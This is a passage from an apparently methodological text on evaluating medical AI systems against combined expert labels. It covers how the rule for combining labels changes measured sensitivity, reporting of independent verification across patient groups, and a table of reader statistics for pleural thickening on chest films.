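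Changing the rule for combining the dermatologists' labels can change a system's measured sensitivity to a rare sign much more than its accuracy. Suppose EM labels 12 of 204 images as showing a sign, and a system finds nine of them, for a sensitivity of 75%. Under another rule, four of the 12 lose the label. If the system had found all four, its sensitivity falls to five out of eight, or 63%. If the four include all three that it missed, its sensitivity rises to 100%. In either case, its accuracy changes by at most two percentage points.

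### Independent verification

The evaluator should report what share of cases had independent verification, both overall and within each inferred class, and how those cases were chosen. An overall percentage alone can hide a class with little or no verification. In the mammography study, pathology supported the malignant labels, while the benign labels rested only on the two radiologists' agreement.

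The report should also break down the shares by patient group. *TRIAGE* warns that label errors may be related to demographics or access to diagnostic procedures. If doctors biopsy fewer lesions in one group, more of that group's cancers may stay labelled benign, and an AI system that misses them will look accurate.

Much of this takes little space. These are the statistical entries for the three radiologists who looked for pleural thickening.

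| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw labels | Counts for all eight answer patterns, 1,692 films |
| Starting values | Majority vote |
| Reader 1's sensitivity | 76.5% (95% interval roughly 55% to 98%) |
| Reader 1's specificity | 98.9% (roughly 98.1% to 99.7%) |
| Check of fit | None possible with three raters |
| Majority labels overruled | 0 |
| Prevalence under the model | 5.4% |
| Prevalence if two readers must say yes | 4.5% |
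| Prevalence if any reader's yes is enough | 10.6% |
| Prevalence if all three must say yes | 2.0% |
| Films verified independently | None |

Verification would start with the 103 men in whom exactly one reader saw thickening. CT scans of these men would directly test the model's estimate that about 16 of them have it.
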